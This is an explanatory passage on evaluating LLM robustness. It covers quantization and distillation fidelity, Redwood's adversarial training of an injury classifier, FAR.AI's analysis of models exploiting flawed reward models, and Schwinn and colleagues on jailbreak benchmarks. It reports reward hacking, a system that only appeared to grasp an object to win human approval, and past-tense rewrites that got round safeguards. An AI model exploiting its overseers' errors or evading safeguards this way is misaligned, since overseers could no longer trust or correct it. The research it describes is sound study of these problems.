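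*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 5.7 bits per weight. The original and compressed versions differed on 124 of 6,531 tokens, or 1.9%. If the differences were independent, about 98% of 200-token replies would contain at least one. A test that required identical replies would therefore fail nearly every compressed model, mostly because of harmless changes in wording.

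The KL divergence is a poor guide to how many tokens change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation between confidences of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) is 0.3. Across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average of 0.02 thus means that about 2% of tokens change. The ratio of the share of changed tokens to the square root of the KL divergence varied fourfold between models and types of text.

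This rule describes averages. Confidences of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) also have a total variation of 0.02, but in that case the choice changes. In another test, which Felicio preregistered, the ratio stayed within its expected range for 37 of 38 compressed models, but it fell below one on computer code for two of the three original models.

The effect of a changed token depends on its position in the reply. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines models that store intermediate results at 4 bits per number. At this precision, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 465 harmful requests that it refused at 16 bits, and the first token differed in every case. Mistral-7B switched from refusal to compliance on 50 requests, and its replies diverged at about the eighth token on average. All of these replies depart from the 16-bit reference, and a judge would also recognise them as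 failures, although nobody altered the requests.

Distilled students can differ from their teachers more freely than compressed copies can from their originals. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest students by around 10%. Students that agreed more with their teachers did not generally score higher, and on two sets of arithmetic problems they scored lower. Student size may explain the lower arithmetic scores, because larger students agreed less with their teachers and larger models tend to be better at arithmetic.

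Ramesh and colleagues also compared students' written reasoning with their teachers' using BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BLEU's correlation with students' accuracy was only 0.01. A student can therefore reach the right answer without following its teacher's steps, though shared wording is a crude test of shared reasoning. The researchers reported no agreement score for open-ended instructions, because free-text responses can't be matched exactly.

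### Any input that produces unacceptable behaviour

In research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, "adversarial example" often means any input that leads to unacceptable behaviour, even if it isn't close to another input. This resembles the broad definition Goodfellow proposed in 2018, but alignment researchers are usually concerned with failures that have serious consequences, whether or not an attacker caused them.

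Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this approach on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The classifier failed when it accepted such a continuation.

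Human contractors decided what counted as an injury. They labelled the training data and then wrote new failures in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote excerpts and continuations by hand, looking for injuries to which the classifier gave a low score.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and contractors labelled the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote text with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

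After each round, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new classifier with the added examples. Because people labeled every new input, this procedure applied the error-region definition with no limit on distance from an original input. In the final comparison, two contractors judged each new failure and a third settled disagreements.

With no ball, there is no robust accuracy to report, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a failure:

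| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After adversarial training, attacks took about twice as long, but the number of injuries missed on ordinary text stayed the same. There were only two misses to begin with, so the test was too small to detect an improvement. Misses were rare more because of a strict threshold than because of adversarial training. Each classifier rejected anything it scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless continuations. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

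Adversarial training did not remove the failures. Those that remained seemed less serious, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. Members of the research team, who used different tactics, found more blatant injuries than the contractors had. Time to failure therefore depends on who is attacking, much as robust accuracy depends on the search for adversarial examples.

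The judge also matters more as the failures become subtler. In the most serious of the ten examples against the final classifier, a girl who has just died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. People could reasonably disagree about whether that sentence introduces an injury. In borderline cases like this, it is hard to tell the classifier's errors from inconsistent judging.

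### Training against a vulnerable overseer

People cannot judge every reply during training, so developers often train another model to do it for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chat models, this is a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score replies. The reward model acts as a teacher, but the main model learns to write replies that score highly instead of copying the teacher's behaviour.

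*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that this arrangement encourages the main model to exploit the helper. If the helper gives some bad replies high scores, those replies are adversarial examples for the helper, and training rewards the main model for finding them. Ordinary optimisation can find them without any intent to deceive, just as a gradient search can find inputs that fool a classifier.

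Suppose a helper is reliable on 99% of replies but scores the other 1%, which are bad, above every good reply. A model that writes one reply at random produces a bad one 1% of the time. If it writes 100 and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the result is bad is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The helper always gives the chosen reply the highest score, so comparing the main model's choices with the helper's scores would show perfect agreement. This is the earlier objection that the disagreement definition assumes the teacher is right, with the added problem that training now selects for the teacher's errors.

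FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk of several training methods. It rates the risk as high when the main model optimises a learned reward, and low to medium when the model only imitates examples, because imitation does not reward replies for fooling anyone. However, a model trained by imitation can do little better than its examples. FAR.AI also rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only audit a finished model, although the risk rises if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

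Imitation can still pass on a teacher's weaknesses. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students trained on a teacher's responses to better resist harmful requests in several languages became less safe instead. The paper attributes this partly to the students amplifying the teacher's vulnerabilities, and partly to borderline training examples and the loss of earlier training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it.

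A more capable helper may not solve the problem. FAR.AI's researchers used less than 14% of the computation that went into training the Go program KataGo to train an opponent for it. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. Go is a narrow game, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models, but reward models have also given high scores to gibberish.

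One remedy in the FAR.AI analysis is to periodically reset the main model to an earlier state and retrain it with the latest helper. If the two training runs produce different behaviour, the first may have exploited a flaw that the latest helper no longer has. Another remedy is to use several independent helpers, so that a reply has to fool all of them. This gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

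Adding human judgement helps only when people notice the fault. The analysis mentions a system that learned to satisfy its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. Human overseers are also teachers who make mistakes, and a model trained for their approval can learn to exploit those mistakes.

### The case for simpler targets

By 2025, tests of language models usually combined a varied set of harmful requests, an automated attack and another model as judge. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the resulting scores don't distinguish whether a model's normal behaviour is acceptable from whether an attack can change it. Some benchmarks, for example, count the reproduction of copyrighted text as a failure of robustness. A model whose developers never trained it to avoid copying may do so without any attack, and it gets a poor robustness score for a design choice. Such copying is an old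 mistake that persists, which counts under the corrupted-instance definition but not under the prediction-change definition.

The judge and the attack also introduce errors. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which model judges were often only slightly better than guessing, and a company can change a proprietary judge between two papers. Automated attacks were also weaker than attacks by skilled people, so a low success rate might reflect a poor attack rather than a robust model.

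Schwinn and colleagues propose testing narrow problems with clear outcomes alongside the realistic ones. For example, a program can detect whether a model has used a slur far more reliably than it can judge harm in general. Researchers can also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. They then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to extract the key has missed it. An image attack with no limit on its changes used to provide a similar check, since it should always succeed. Schwinn and colleagues also want openly available models and shared leaderboards, so that other teams can repeat each test.

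Schwinn and colleagues discuss objections to their own position. A model can pass a narrow test and remain easy to misuse. For example, people got round the safeguards of most leading models by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Testing the model alone also leaves out the filters and monitoring that surround it in real products, and new models may make a simple test obsolete within months. Schwinn and colleagues therefore do not propose abandoning realistic tests, and they invited other researchers to challenge their position and help reassess it after a year or more. In concurrent work, Rando and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the difficulty of measuring progress.
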